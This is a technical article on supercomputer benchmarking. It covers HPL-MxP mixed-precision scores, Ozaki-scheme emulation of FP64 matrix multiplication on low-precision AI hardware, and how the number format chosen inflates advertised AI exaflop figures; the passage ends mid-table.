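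The factorization is also necessary for matrices with smaller diagonal entries. Dongarra and Luszczek report that on larger matrices from a generator of such matrices, GMRES without L and U took more than 700 iterations, against a limit of 50.

The two researchers then solved random systems in FP64 without pivoting or an enlarged diagonal, and compared the errors with those from ordinary elimination. The errors were 100 to 1,000 times larger in the best cases and 100,000 times larger in the worst. They also varied much more from one matrix to the next. The researchers considered the bad cases common enough to warrant preventive measures.

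FP64 can lose five digits and still have about eleven left, but FP16 has only about three to begin with. Refinement can sometimes recover the lost accuracy. In the two-equation example, three-digit elimination without pivoting gave the useless answer x = 0 and y = 1, yet one correction with the same factors brings it to x = 1 and y = 0.9999. But errors have many more chances to build up in a large matrix, and the factors can become too inaccurate for GMRES to use.

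Every official HPL-MxP solution has to pass HPL's own test, so these experiments do not suggest that the solutions are inaccurate. They do mean that the reported speed applies only to matrices that don't need pivoting. An engineer whose matrix needs it would have to put the searches and row swaps back, and would get a smaller speedup than the benchmark shows.

### The scores

TOP500 published the HPL-MxP scores below in June 2026, except CHIE-4's, which comes from TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025). TOP500 (2026) gave no newer scores in its November highlights. The last column shows each score divided by the machine's FP64 peak (Rpeak) on the HPL list.

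| System | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL | HPL-MxP ÷ Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 | about 22 |

The ratio of the two scores depends mainly on how much faster the chip is in FP16 than in FP64. It also depends on how close each run came to its own peak:

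HPL-MxP ÷ HPL = (FP16 peak ÷ FP64 peak) × (share of FP16 peak reached ÷ share of FP64 peak reached)

LineShine is the simplest case. It has only CPUs, and TOP500 attributes its modest ratio to the lack of low-precision accelerators. A processor that fits four 16-bit numbers into the space of one 64-bit number has an FP16 peak four times its FP64 peak. If LineShine's processors do this, the machine reached about 72 percent of its FP16 peak, against 80 percent of its FP64 peak, and 4 × 72 ÷ 80 gives the 3.6 in the table. A ratio slightly below 4 is expected, because faster arithmetic leaves the processors waiting for data more of the time.

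El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is 9.2 times its HPL score, although the MI300A's matrix units are only 8 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64. Assuming that the HPL-MxP factorization used FP16, the machine reached about 33 percent of its matrix units' peak in HPL and about 38 percent in HPL-MxP. The difference may well arise because HPL-MxP omits row swaps and because using 16-bit numbers reduces the amount of data moved between chips. The TOP500 list uses a lower FP64 peak, which would raise the chip's FP16-to-FP64 ratio to nearly 16, well above the 9.2 ratio between the scores.

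Aurora has the highest ratio of the four exascale machines in the table because its HPL score is weak. It reached only 51 percent of its listed peak, partly because that run left out some of the nodes. Its HPL-MxP score is 5.9 times its FP64 peak, the same as El Capitan's, so the high ratio does not come from unusually good low-precision performance. If Aurora had reached the same share of its peak in HPL as El Capitan did, its ratio would be about 9.1.

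Software can also change the ratio. In May 2022 Frontier's ratio was only 6.2. Since then, on nearly the same hardware, its HPL score has risen by 23 percent and its mixed-precision score by 66 percent. The mixed-precision score evidently rose more because engineers had more left to learn about the newer test.

CHIE-4 ranked 17th in the world on HPL in November 2025 and fifth on HPL-MxP. Its HPL run reached 89 percent of the listed FP64 peak, so the ratio of 24.4 between its two scores is explained by its chips, not by a poor HPL score. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that Nvidia lowered FP64 performance from its Hopper generation to Blackwell. No machine can run faster than its peak, so the last column of the table also gives a minimum for the ratio of each system's low-precision peak to its listed FP64 peak. For CHIE-4 that minimum is about 22, nearly four times El Capitan's. This advantage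 may not all come from 16-bit arithmetic, because operators had started to submit FP8 results at around the time CHIE-4 entered the ranking.

### Should a benchmark reward low precision?

Lockwood calls HPL-MxP "problematic" because he thinks it rewards very low precision above everything else. An operator who switches the factorization from FP16 to FP8 can almost double the score while solving the same problem to the same accuracy. On El Capitan, this could in principle raise the score to about 33 exaflop/s. Lockwood objects that the score cannot be used to distinguish a machine that is good at FP64-class work from one that merely has a large speed gap between its fast and slow formats.

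The HPL-MxP home page describes the benchmark as a way to unite traditional simulation with machine learning. The benchmark shows that scientific computing can sometimes use hardware designed for AI. Dongarra and Luszczek stress that inputs and outputs have the same precision as in HPL and that only the internal steps differ. They acknowledge that the lower-precision formats behave differently from FP64 and may not suit every user.

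Another cited benefit is lower energy use. At its HPL speed, El Capitan would take 49 minutes to solve a system of 20 million equations and, at 29.7 megawatts, would use about 24 megawatt-hours. At its HPL-MxP speed, it would take just over five minutes and use about 2.6 megawatt-hours if it drew the same power.

Getting an equally accurate answer faster helps anyone who has that problem to solve, so doubling the score by using FP8 is not in itself cheating. Lockwood's objection is still reasonable because the benchmark's matrix is so easy. Less accurate factors would require many more GMRES iterations on a difficult matrix, or prevent a solution altogether, but they add almost no work on this one. In the best case, each pass multiplies the error by the format's rounding error. FP16 would then need about 4 passes after the first solution to reach 16 digits, FP8 (E4M3) about 13 and FP4 about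 26, all within the limit of 50. Real factorizations accumulate more error and would need more passes, but for 10 million equations, going from 4 passes to 26 adds only about a thousandth of a percent to the arithmetic.

Little else discouraged operators from using lower precision, so the rules had to set a minimum. The earlier version, still online in April 2024, had none and mentioned 16-bit arithmetic only as an example. According to Lockwood, FP8 submissions began to appear around SC25, the supercomputing conference held in November 2025, and the rules changed after it became clear that formats shorter than FP16 "broke the benchmark rankings". The new wording, which he quotes, makes 16-bit floating point the lowest precision allowed.

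The idea of a 16-bit minimum was slightly older than that. Dongarra and Luszczek had already given FP16 as the minimum precision for the factors in their description of the benchmark, dated 23 September 2025, basing this on Carson and Higham's numerical analysis. But the paper's introduction says the factorization is likely to use "16-bit or lower" precision. Perhaps the designers had always regarded FP16 as the sensible minimum and made it binding only when FP8 results arrived. Lockwood's account is the main evidence for the order of events, and the exact date of the change is unclear.

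The new wording refers to the 16-bit format in the IEEE 754 standard, which is FP16, so a strict reading would exclude BF16 as well as INT8.

The minimum makes new scores easier to compare with older 16-bit ones, since operators can no longer double a score by halving the width of the number format. FP8 and FP4 circuits, however fast, therefore can't raise an HPL-MxP score. It is unclear what happened to results from before the change. TOP500's June 2026 announcement describes CHIE-4's ratio as the largest in the field but doesn't state which number format was used.

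## Can low-precision hardware deliver double-precision results?

HPL-MxP reaches FP64 accuracy by refining a rough answer, which works for linear equations but not for most other calculations. Emulated FP64 is more general. Software replaces each FP64 matrix multiplication with a set of low-precision multiplications and combines their results into a product about as accurate as the original. The rest of the program can stay as it is. Interest in emulation has grown because FP64 units are now a much smaller share of the hardware in chips designed for AI.

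### FP64 on recent chips

The table below gives dense peak rates in trillions of operations per second. The rates for Nvidia's B200, B300 and Rubin are from *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026). Those for the H100 and for the LX2, the processor in China's LineShine, are from *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026). The others are from Nvidia's and AMD's data sheets.

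| Chip | FP64 | FP16 | FP8 | INT8 | FP16 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 7.8 | 125 | none | none | 16 |
| Nvidia A100 | 19.5 | 312 | none | 624 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,980 | 1,989 | 15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 61 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 150 | 1,875 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 250 | 121 |
| AMD MI300A | 122.6 | 981 | 1,961 | 1,961 | 8 |
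| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 32 |
| LX2 | 60.3 | 240 | none | 960 | 4 |

From the V100 to the H100, Nvidia raised FP64 and FP16 rates together. The B200 has more than twice the H100's FP16 rate but little more than half its FP64 rate. For the B300, Nvidia shifted the matrix units towards FP4, raising peak FP4 from 9,000 to 14,000 teraflop/s, while FP64 fell to less than a sixth of the V100's 2017 rate. Rubin raises FP64 to about 33 teraflop/s, half the H100's rate, while its FP8 rate is nearly nine times the H100's.

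AMD's MI355X also has a lower FP64 matrix rate than the older MI300A. But AMD has kept a product for scientific users, the MI430X, and promoted its native FP64 at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026. TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026) reported that Joseph George, who heads AMD's AI and supercomputing business, had said in June that the company would not give up FP64 in the near term because fields such as scientific computing and simulation cannot compromise on precision.

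The LX2 is the least specialised for AI. It has no FP8 matrix arithmetic, and its FP16 rate is four times its FP64 rate, which fits LineShine's modest HPL-MxP score. Lockwood calls LineShine an "FP64-first system" but doubts that the market for such chips is large enough to sustain a commercial product line. The LX2 seems to have been designed for a single machine.

### Multiplying in slices

Suppose a computer can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to compute 1234 × 5678. It can split 1234 into the slices 12 and 34, and 5678 into 56 and 78, then multiply each slice of the first number by each slice of the second.

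| Product | Result | Place value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 56 | 672 | 10,000 | 6,720,000 |
| 12 × 78 | 936 | 100 | 93,600 |
| 34 × 56 | 1,904 | 100 | 190,400 |
| 34 × 78 | 2,652 | 1 | 2,652 |

The contributions add up to 7,006,652, the exact answer. Skipping the last product would save a quarter of the work and give 7,004,000, an error of about 0.04 percent.

The Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does this with whole matrices. To multiply A by B, the software goes through four steps:

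1. It scales each row of A and each column of B by a power of two and cuts off the fractions, which turns the entries into large whole numbers.
2. It cuts the bits of every entry into slices. The leading slices of all the entries in A form one matrix, the next slices form another, and so on. It does the same with B.
3. The chip's matrix units multiply the slice matrices of A by those of B.
4. The software multiplies each result by the power of two that belongs to its place, adds the results together and undoes the scaling.

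The third step involves no rounding. An INT8 number is at most 128 in size, so the product of two is at most 2¹⁴. The matrix units add these products in 32-bit integers, which hold values up to about 2³¹, so they can add 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) products before a total might overflow. Any remaining error comes from cutting off digits at the start and from adding and rounding the results at the end.

An FP64 significand has 53 bits, counting the hidden leading 1. A simple implementation needs eight INT8 slices to hold it, because each slice uses one of its eight bits for a sign. Only the leading slice needs a sign, so Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, recover the bit lost in each lower slice by carrying. In their example, 123 × 256 + 200 has a lower slice of 200, which is too large for a signed 8-bit number, so they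 rewrite the sum as 124 × 256 − 56. Carrying reduces the number of slices to seven.

Multiplying each of the seven slices of A by each of the seven slices of B takes 49 matrix multiplications. Dropping the smallest contributions, as in the decimal example, leaves 28, compared with 36 for eight slices. One FP64 matrix multiplication therefore takes at least 28 INT8 ones. To save time, the INT8 unit must be well over 28 times as fast as the FP64 unit, because slicing and adding also take time. The B200's INT8 unit is nominally about 120 times as fast.

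### Multiplying with remainders

The number of slice products grows with the square of the number of slices. Ozaki and colleagues later developed Ozaki-II, a version in which the work grows only in proportion to the number of digits. It relies on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a whole number from its remainders.

A computer can multiply 17 by 23 using the divisors 7, 8 and 9, no two of which share a factor. For each divisor, it multiplies the remainders of 17 and 23 instead of the full numbers.

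| Divisor | Remainder of 17 | Remainder of 23 | Product | Remainder of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 4 |

Only one number from 0 to 503 leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4 when divided by 7, 8 and 9 (7 × 8 × 9 = 504), and that is 391, the correct product. The computer can calculate it without searching, using a fixed weight for each divisor that leaves a remainder of 1 with that divisor and 0 with the other two. Here the weights are 288, 441 and 280, so the sum is 6 × 288 + 7 × 441 + 4 × 280 = 5,935, which leaves a remainder of 391 when divided by 504.

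For matrices, the software again converts the entries to large whole numbers. For each divisor, it then makes one matrix of remainders from A and one from B, and the matrix units multiply the two. Unlike slices, remainders for different divisors never have to be multiplied together, so each divisor adds just one matrix multiplication.

The product of the divisors must exceed any possible result. Multiplying two 53-bit numbers gives up to 106 bits. INT8 can hold the remainders for divisors up to 256 if the remainders run from −128 to 127 instead of from 0 to 255. Uchino and colleagues start at 256 and work down through 255, 253, 251 and so on, skipping any number that shares a factor with an earlier one. Fourteen divisors are enough, so 14 INT8 multiplications replace the 28 or more that slicing needs.

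### From INT8 to FP8

Whole numbers suit both methods, and INT8 was the obvious choice while chips ran it as fast as FP8, but the B300 and Rubin run it more slowly. Rubin's INT8 peak is 250 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by 14 gives fewer than 18 trillion FP64-equivalent operations per second, and the chip's native FP64 units are nearly twice as fast.

Rubin's FP8 units are 70 times as fast as its INT8 units, but FP8 uses four of its eight bits for an exponent, which doesn't help with remainders. It can represent every whole number from −16 to 16, but skips some outside that range. This limits the divisors to 32 or less. Uchino and colleagues calculate that all the usable divisors together cover less than 48 of the 106 bits required.

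They therefore write each remainder as two FP8 numbers, much as 1234 splits into 12 and 34. Multiplying two such pairs normally takes four products, but they need only three with either of two methods. One is Karatsuba's method, which replaces two of the products with a single product of sums. To multiply 1234 by 5678, for example, it computes 12 × 56 = 672, 34 × 78 = 2,652 and (12 + 34) × (56 + 78) = 6,164. Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves 2,840, which is the sum of the two remaining products, 12 × 78 and 34 × 56.

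The other way uses a divisor that is a perfect square, such as 1,089 = 33². If the two remainders are 33a + b and 33c + d, their product contains the term 1,089ac, which always leaves a remainder of zero, so it can be skipped.

With six square divisors and six others, 12 divisors are enough, and 12 × 3 gives 36 FP8 multiplications.

| Format | Slicing, all products | Slicing, smallest dropped | Remainders |
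|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 49 | 28 | 14 |
| FP8 | 121 | 66 | 36 |

Both remainder counts rise by one if the software uses an extra low-precision multiplication to choose the scaling more accurately. By these counts, FP8 arithmetic has to be about two and a half times as fast as INT8 for the two to perform equally. INT8 is therefore the better choice on the B200, where the two rates are equal, while FP8 is better by a wide margin on Rubin.

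Lower counts may be possible. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Hoefler (2026) treated the choice of divisors as an optimisation problem and found an FP8 scheme that needs fewer multiplications than any earlier one, as well as schemes for FP6 and FP4.

### How fast is it?

Nvidia's specifications for Rubin list emulated FP64 matrix multiplication at about 200 teraflop/s, against 33 for native FP64. Satoshi Matsuoka, director of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, points out in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) that Nvidia had never before given emulation its own column in a specification. The 200 teraflop/s figure is an FP64-equivalent rate, like an HPL-MxP score. If each emulated FP64 multiplication takes 37 FP8 multiplications, the chip would be doing about 7,400 trillion FP8 operations per second.

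That is only 42 percent of the 473 teraflop/s of emulated FP64 that the FP8 peak would allow. Matsuoka suspects that the time spent converting the inputs into remainders causes the shortfall, especially for matrices of moderate size, and proposes testing this by measuring the speed over a range of sizes. If that is the cause, better software could nearly double the speed, although this prediction comes from a mathematical model rather than a measurement.

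Uchino and colleagues measured the remainder method on six machines. The results for two of them, given as multiples of each chip's native FP64 speed, show how much performance depends on the hardware and the matrix. Size refers to the square result matrix, and each range covers different lengths of the rows and columns multiplied to produce it.

| Chip and result size | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
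| B200, 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| B200, 16,384 × 16,384 | 1.3 to 3.9 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| RTX 5080, 1,024 × 1,024 | 4.8 to 15 | 3.7 to 5.0 |
| RTX 5080, 8,192 × 8,192 | 7.4 to 24 | 4.3 to 9.4 |

On the B200, emulation made small matrix multiplications slower. As matrices get larger, the work of multiplying them grows faster than the work of converting their entries, so the conversion is worthwhile only for large matrices. The RTX 5080 is a gaming card with very little FP64 hardware, so its native FP64 performance is easy to beat.

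The same caution applies to the largest reported speedups. Hoefler reports emulation up to 83 times as fast as native FP64 on a B300, which would be about 100 teraflop/s at the chip's native peak of 1.2 teraflop/s. Schwarz and colleagues report a speedup of only 2.3 times on a GB200, but its native FP64 peak is 40 teraflop/s, which gives about 92 teraflop/s. The emulated speeds are nearly the same, and most of the difference in speedup reflects how much FP64 hardware Nvidia removed from the B300.

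### Can it guarantee the accuracy?

Emulation's main numerical weakness is the shared scale. FP64 gives every number its own exponent, but the Ozaki scheme scales a whole row or column together, so small entries next to large ones lose digits. Suppose a computer multiplies the lists (1234, 5.678) and (1, 10,000) entry by entry and adds the results. The exact answer is 1,234 + 56,780 = 58,014. If the computer keeps only four digits, counted from the leading digit of the largest entry in each list, the lists become (1234, 5) and (0, 10,000), and the result is 50,000, which is 14 percent too low.

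Early implementations left users to choose the number of slices. Schwarz and colleagues at Nvidia consider that unsafe, because a user who chooses too few gets a wrong answer without warning. Their software inspects the matrices and calculates how many extra digits they need.

The calculation uses only exponents. In the example, the largest entries are 1234 (about 10³) and 10,000 (10⁴). Their product would be about 10⁷, but they are in different positions, so they are never multiplied together. The largest actual product is 5.678 × 10,000, around 10⁴. The exponents 7 and 4 differ by three, so three extra digits are needed. With seven digits, the lists become (1234.000, 5.678) and (1.00, 10,000.00), and the answer is exact. The software does this in binary for every row and column and adds one more bit for safety. To save time, it works with the largest and smallest exponents in blocks of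 entries, which can overestimate the number of bits needed but never underestimate it.

Covering the entire range of FP64 would take about 2,100 bits per number. When the matrices need too many slices to be worthwhile, the software runs the multiplication on the chip's native FP64 units. Inspecting the matrices adds less than 10 percent to the running time.

James Demmel and colleagues designed a test to expose arithmetic of this kind, and the Nvidia team ran it on 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The entries in matrix A span an increasingly wide range of sizes and those in matrix B span the opposite range, so large numbers are always multiplied by small ones. Emulation with a fixed number of bits failed once the range became wide enough. When the safeguards were on, the software switched to the native units, which kept errors at the level of ordinary FP64. In a separate experiment with random numbers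 between 0 and 1, emulation met the strictest of Demmel's accuracy grades without switching to the native units.

The team also tested emulation in a standard library routine for QR factorization, which breaks a matrix into two simpler ones and is common in data fitting. On the server edition of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 card, the routine ran up to 3.7 times as fast as with native FP64 and was just as accurate. Most multiplications needed eight or nine slices. When the team fixed the precision at 55 bits instead, the routine was slightly faster, but its errors grew with the size of the matrix. Emulated multiplication alone was up to 13.2 times as fast on the same card. The factorization gained less because it also includes steps that emulation doesn't speed up.

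This is good evidence that emulation can match FP64 in matrix multiplication, although it comes from the company with the most to gain. The guarantee also depends on having native FP64 hardware to fall back on. On a B300, a multiplication that falls back to native FP64 would run at 1.2 teraflop/s instead of about 100.

### Objections from AMD and others

Kampman (2026) reported from SC26, in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*, that AMD argues the Ozaki scheme fits fewer than 10 percent of scientific computing workloads and triples memory use. AMD is selling a chip with native FP64, while Nvidia is selling chips that need emulation. Four days before Kampman's report, Nvidia (2026) announced new FP64 algorithms for its cuBLAS library and wrote that many simulations, from molecular chemistry to materials science, spend most of their time multiplying dense matrices.

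Both claims can be true, because the benefit depends on how much of its time a program spends on matrix multiplication. Rubin's emulated rate is about six times its native rate. With emulation, a program that spends 80 percent of its time on matrix multiplication would run three times as fast, while one that spends 10 percent would run about 9 percent faster.

#### Work other than matrix multiplication

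Emulation offers little to programs that add long lists of numbers or update each point of a grid from its neighbours. These programs use each number only a few times, too few to justify the many operations needed to convert it into slices or remainders. A large matrix multiplication uses each number thousands of times, so the conversion is a small part of the total work.

One reply is that such work rarely needs much arithmetic speed, because it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Matsuoka's example is a grid update that does half an operation per byte of data. Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes per second, so the update could use at most 11 teraflop/s, and the native units can supply 33. But the B300's memory could support 4 teraflop/s for the same update, over three times what its FP64 units can do, so even a program that does little arithmetic is limited by them.

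Matsuoka goes further, arguing that FP8 could take over most of this work as well if the software kept the slices or remainders on the chip instead of writing them to main memory. Matsuoka's analysis does find exceptions. With current conversion overhead, multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a single list of numbers would still run better on native FP64 units. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many simulations of fluids and materials use, would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300 for a grid of 1,024 points per side, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory were the only limit. That would still be faster than the B300's native FP64, but Matsuoka thinks reaching the memory limit would require hardware changes.

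Programmers can sometimes rewrite a problem so that emulation applies. Lockwood describes an Nvidia fluid-simulation method that replaces Fourier transforms with emulated matrix multiplications. It needs the same heavy communication between processors as Fourier transforms, but it does not require an evenly spaced grid.

#### Memory

AMD's point about memory is well founded. Three FP64 matrices of 16,384 × 16,384 take up 6.4 gigabytes. Uchino and colleagues calculate that multiplying two of them to produce the third needs another 27 gigabytes of working space with INT8 and 55 with FP8. As Lockwood notes, many scientific programs are already short of memory.

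The usual remedy is to compute the result in pieces. By the same formula, blocks of 4,096 × 4,096 would reduce the INT8 working space to about 3 gigabytes. Smaller blocks save memory but slow the computation, because they use the matrix units less efficiently and because the software has to convert the inputs again for each block unless it stores the converted versions.

#### Ill-conditioned problems and IEEE 754

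An ill-conditioned problem magnifies small errors in the arithmetic, and the small errors in emulation differ from those in native FP64. Adding slices or remainders can make the multiplication more accurate than FP64; the Nvidia team's software could use up to 200 bits. The remaining steps still run in FP64, where an ill-conditioned problem is as difficult as it is on native hardware.

The IEEE 754 standard also specifies how to handle exceptional cases. Dividing by zero gives infinity, and a meaningless operation like infinity minus infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Programs use these values to detect errors. The Ozaki scheme can't process them, so the software by Schwarz and colleagues scans the inputs and switches to native FP64 if it finds any. But when a calculation overflows partway through, the software doesn't always produce the infinity or NaN that FP64 would. It also treats negative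 zero as ordinary zero. A program that depends on such details would need checking before switching to emulation.

Emulation can be more reproducible than ordinary FP64. Rounding makes the result of an FP64 sum depend on the order of the additions, which can vary from run to run on a parallel machine. The Ozaki scheme adds its low-precision products exactly, so the order doesn't affect their sum.

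### Should emulated FP64 count in the TOP500?

The TOP500 doesn't accept HPL runs that use the Ozaki scheme. Its rules exclude "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic", to keep the numbers comparable across all computers (TOP500, 2026). Taken literally, this wording covers the INT8 version. It is less clear whether it covers the FP8 version, which multiplies the matrices on floating-point units but still uses some integer arithmetic to convert the inputs and assemble the result. Either way, the FP8 version would break the rule that the (2/3)n³ operations must be in double precision.

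Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, thinks the exclusion makes little sense now that so many chips are built for low precision. The Ozaki scheme can produce equally accurate answers much faster than FP64 hardware, and someone who needs a system of equations solved has no reason to care which circuits did the arithmetic. The line between hardware and software is also somewhat arbitrary. A native FP64 multiplier builds its result from many one-bit products. A chip that assembled FP64 results from FP8 products in its own circuits would presumably be allowed, because the exclusion mentions only software.

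The case for the ban is that people read an HPL score as a sign of how well a machine handles FP64 work in general. On paper, one exaflop/s takes about 30,000 Rubin chips with native FP64 and 5,000 with emulation. It takes more than 800,000 B300s natively, but around 10,000 at the emulated speed that Hoefler's result implies. A B300 cluster could rank among the exascale machines while running most other FP64 programs at about one-hundredth of its score. HPL scores already overstate the general FP64 performance of machines that are good at multiplying matrices, and emulation would make the overstatement much larger.

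With emulation, an HPL score would also depend on the chosen precision, as HPL-MxP scores already do. AIST, a Japanese research institute, ran HPL-MxP on its ABCI 3.0 system in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and the machine appeared in the ranking twice, in sixth and tenth place. For 20 million equations, HPL's error check requires only about 25 correct bits. By a rough estimate, that would take seven or eight remainders instead of 14, which would nearly double the speed. If the TOP500 allowed emulation, it would have to set a minimum number of bits and find a way to verify it.

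The gain inside HPL could be smaller than these peak rates suggest. HPL updates its matrix with long, narrow strips, which were 384 columns wide on Aurora. The emulation software must combine the remainders for every entry of the result, however narrow the strips are. In Uchino and colleagues' timing model for the INT8 version, this requires about 124 bytes of memory traffic per entry. At full hardware speed, a B200 would then reach about 42 teraflop/s with strips 384 wide, hardly better than its native 37. Strips 4,096 wide would raise that to nearly 200, but would slow the factorization of each strip. Software that combined the remainders without going through main memory would be faster at any width.

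### The move to ACM

At the SC25 conference in November 2025, the TOP500's organisers announced that they would hand the list over to SIGHPC, the high-performance computing group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Lockwood hoped that the move would bring the time and energy needed to sort out the list's rules. The handover followed in June 2026, according to ISC High Performance's *ISC 2026 Concludes with Record Attendees and TOP500 Moves to ACM* (2026). A new technical committee was to produce the list from November.

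The move doesn't seem to have changed the rule so far. The TOP500's call for 2026 entries, which covers the November list, still contains the ban. The call describes the June conference as upcoming, so it wouldn't reflect any decision the new committee made afterwards, but coverage of the November results gives no sign of one. Xinhua's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026) still described LineShine's winning score as a double-precision Linpack result.

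The new steering committee keeps Jack Dongarra, Erich Strohmaier and Horst Simon, who ran the ranking before. It adds Christine Harvey, who chairs SIGHPC, along with Wu Feng, Anders Jensen and Satoshi Matsuoka. Any proposal to allow emulation would therefore come before a committee that includes one of emulation's most prominent advocates.

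## What do announcements of AI exaflops count?

Companies usually calculate the exaflops they announce for an AI system by multiplying the number of chips by the data sheet's peak rate for the lowest-precision format the chip supports. Some use the sparse rate, which is higher still. Companies seldom run a benchmark before the announcement, and they can publish the calculated figure before building anything.

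Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs show how much the exaflop count depends on the number format. The last row follows from the chip's FP64 rate of 33 teraflop/s.

| Format | Theoretical peak of the same 40,000 GPUs (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|
| FP4, running models | 2,000 |
| FP4, training models | 1,400 |
| FP8 | 700 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 160 |
| TF32 | 80 |
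| FP64 | 1.3 |

A company could describe this data centre as a 2-zettaflop system or a 1.3-exaflop one, and either figure would be a theoretical peak.

### Google's Ironwood pod

Ironwood is the seventh generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit). A fast private network links up to 9,216 of the chips into a pod. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) lists a peak of 4,614 teraflop/s per chip, or 42.5 exaflop/s for a full pod. Google described this as more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, "which offers just 1.7 Exaflops per pod".

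The sentence making the comparison doesn't state a number format, but the captions of the charts below it refer to peak FP8 performance. El Capitan's figure was its HPL score in the TOP500 list of November 2024, 1.742 exaflop/s. Google therefore compared a theoretical FP8 peak with a measured FP64 speed. The Ironwood rate appears to be dense, since Google lists only one rate and doesn't call it sparse. (The chip's "SparseCore" is a separate circuit for the large tables used in ranking and recommendation, and has nothing to do with skipping zeros in matrix multiplication.)

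The November 2024 list gave El Capitan 11,039,616 cores, which at 252 per MI300A comes to 43,808 chips. Each chip has a peak of 1,961.2 teraflop/s in dense FP8, so the system had a theoretical FP8 peak of 85.9 exaflop/s, about twice that of the Ironwood pod. The current list implies 45,000 chips, which brings the peak to 88 exaflop/s.

The corrected comparison still favours Ironwood. Each chip has 2.4 times the FP8 peak of an MI300A. Google puts the pod's power at nearly 10 megawatts, while El Capitan used about 29 during its HPL run, so Ironwood offers roughly 40 percent more FP8 peak per megawatt. That is a respectable lead for a newer chip designed only for AI, but far less than a factor of 24.

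Changing formats can also exaggerate progress between generations of the same product. According to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*, a pod of the older TPU v5p reached 8.22 exaflop/s in INT8 and 4.11 in BF16. Ironwood's FP8 figure is about five times the v5p's INT8 figure and ten times its BF16 figure.

In *Hold your exaflops! Why comparing AI clusters to supercomputers is bananas*, Buntz (2025) called Google's comparison fundamentally misleading and tested the effect of precision on an Nvidia A100. Multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices was about 15 times faster in FP16 than in FP64, close to the data sheet's ratio of 16. But when Buntz added millions of numbers in FP16, the result was NaN, presumably because the total overflowed.

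### Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack

In June 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced racks for scientific computing with up to 144 Rubin GPUs. For each rack, it advertised more than 7 exaflops of "AI for science" and 5 petaflop/s of native FP64. Nvidia doesn't state the number format of the larger figure in the announcement, but we can infer it with little doubt from the chip's specifications.

| Format | Peak per GPU (petaflop/s) | Peak of 144 GPUs (exaflop/s) |
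|---|---|---|
| FP4, running models | 50 | 7.2 |
| FP4, training models | 35 | 5.0 |
| FP8 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| FP64 | 0.033 | 0.0048 |

Only the FP4 rate for running finished models exceeds 7 exaflop/s, and it is less clear whether that rate should be called dense. The FP4 training rate is exactly twice the FP8 rate, as expected from numbers half as long, but the FP4 rate for running models is 43 percent higher than the training rate. The extra speed presumably comes from skipping or compressing part of the work.

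Nvidia specifies "native" FP64 because it also advertises a higher emulated rate, which would come to about 29 petaflop/s for the rack. All these figures are theoretical or projected. At the announcement, Nvidia expected manufacturers to have the systems available in the fourth quarter of 2026.

At 5 petaflop/s per rack, an FP64 peak of 1 exaflop/s takes 200 racks, or 28,800 GPUs. By Nvidia's AI figure, the same installation would be a 1,400-exaflop system. That is nearly 800 times El Capitan's HPL score of 1.809 exaflop/s, but the installation's FP64 peak would be only about a third of El Capitan's, which is listed as 2.821 exaflop/s.

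Nvidia prints the FP64 rate beside the AI rate, so readers can see the difference. But elsewhere in the announcement, Nvidia says that Blue Lion, a German supercomputer due in 2027, will have about 30 times the computing power of its predecessor, without specifying a number format.

### Oracle's zettascale clusters

Oracle (2024) began taking orders in September 2024 for what it called the first zettascale cloud cluster, with up to 131,072 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and 2.4 zettaflop/s of peak performance. Oracle did not state the number format. The total works out to 18.3 petaflop/s per GPU. The B200's dense FP4 peak is 9 petaflop/s, so Oracle must have used the sparse FP4 rate of 18 petaflop/s and rounded the total up.

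The same announcement advertised a cluster of 65,536 H200 GPUs at 260 exaflop/s. That is just under 4 petaflop/s per GPU, twice the dense FP8 rate of the closely related H100, so the figure is for sparse FP8. The advertised speed of the Blackwell cluster is more than nine times that of the H200 cluster. The Blackwell cluster has twice as many GPUs, each GPU is about 2.3 times as fast in the same format, and quoting FP4 instead of FP8 doubles the figure again.

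| Format | Theoretical peak of 131,072 B200s (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|
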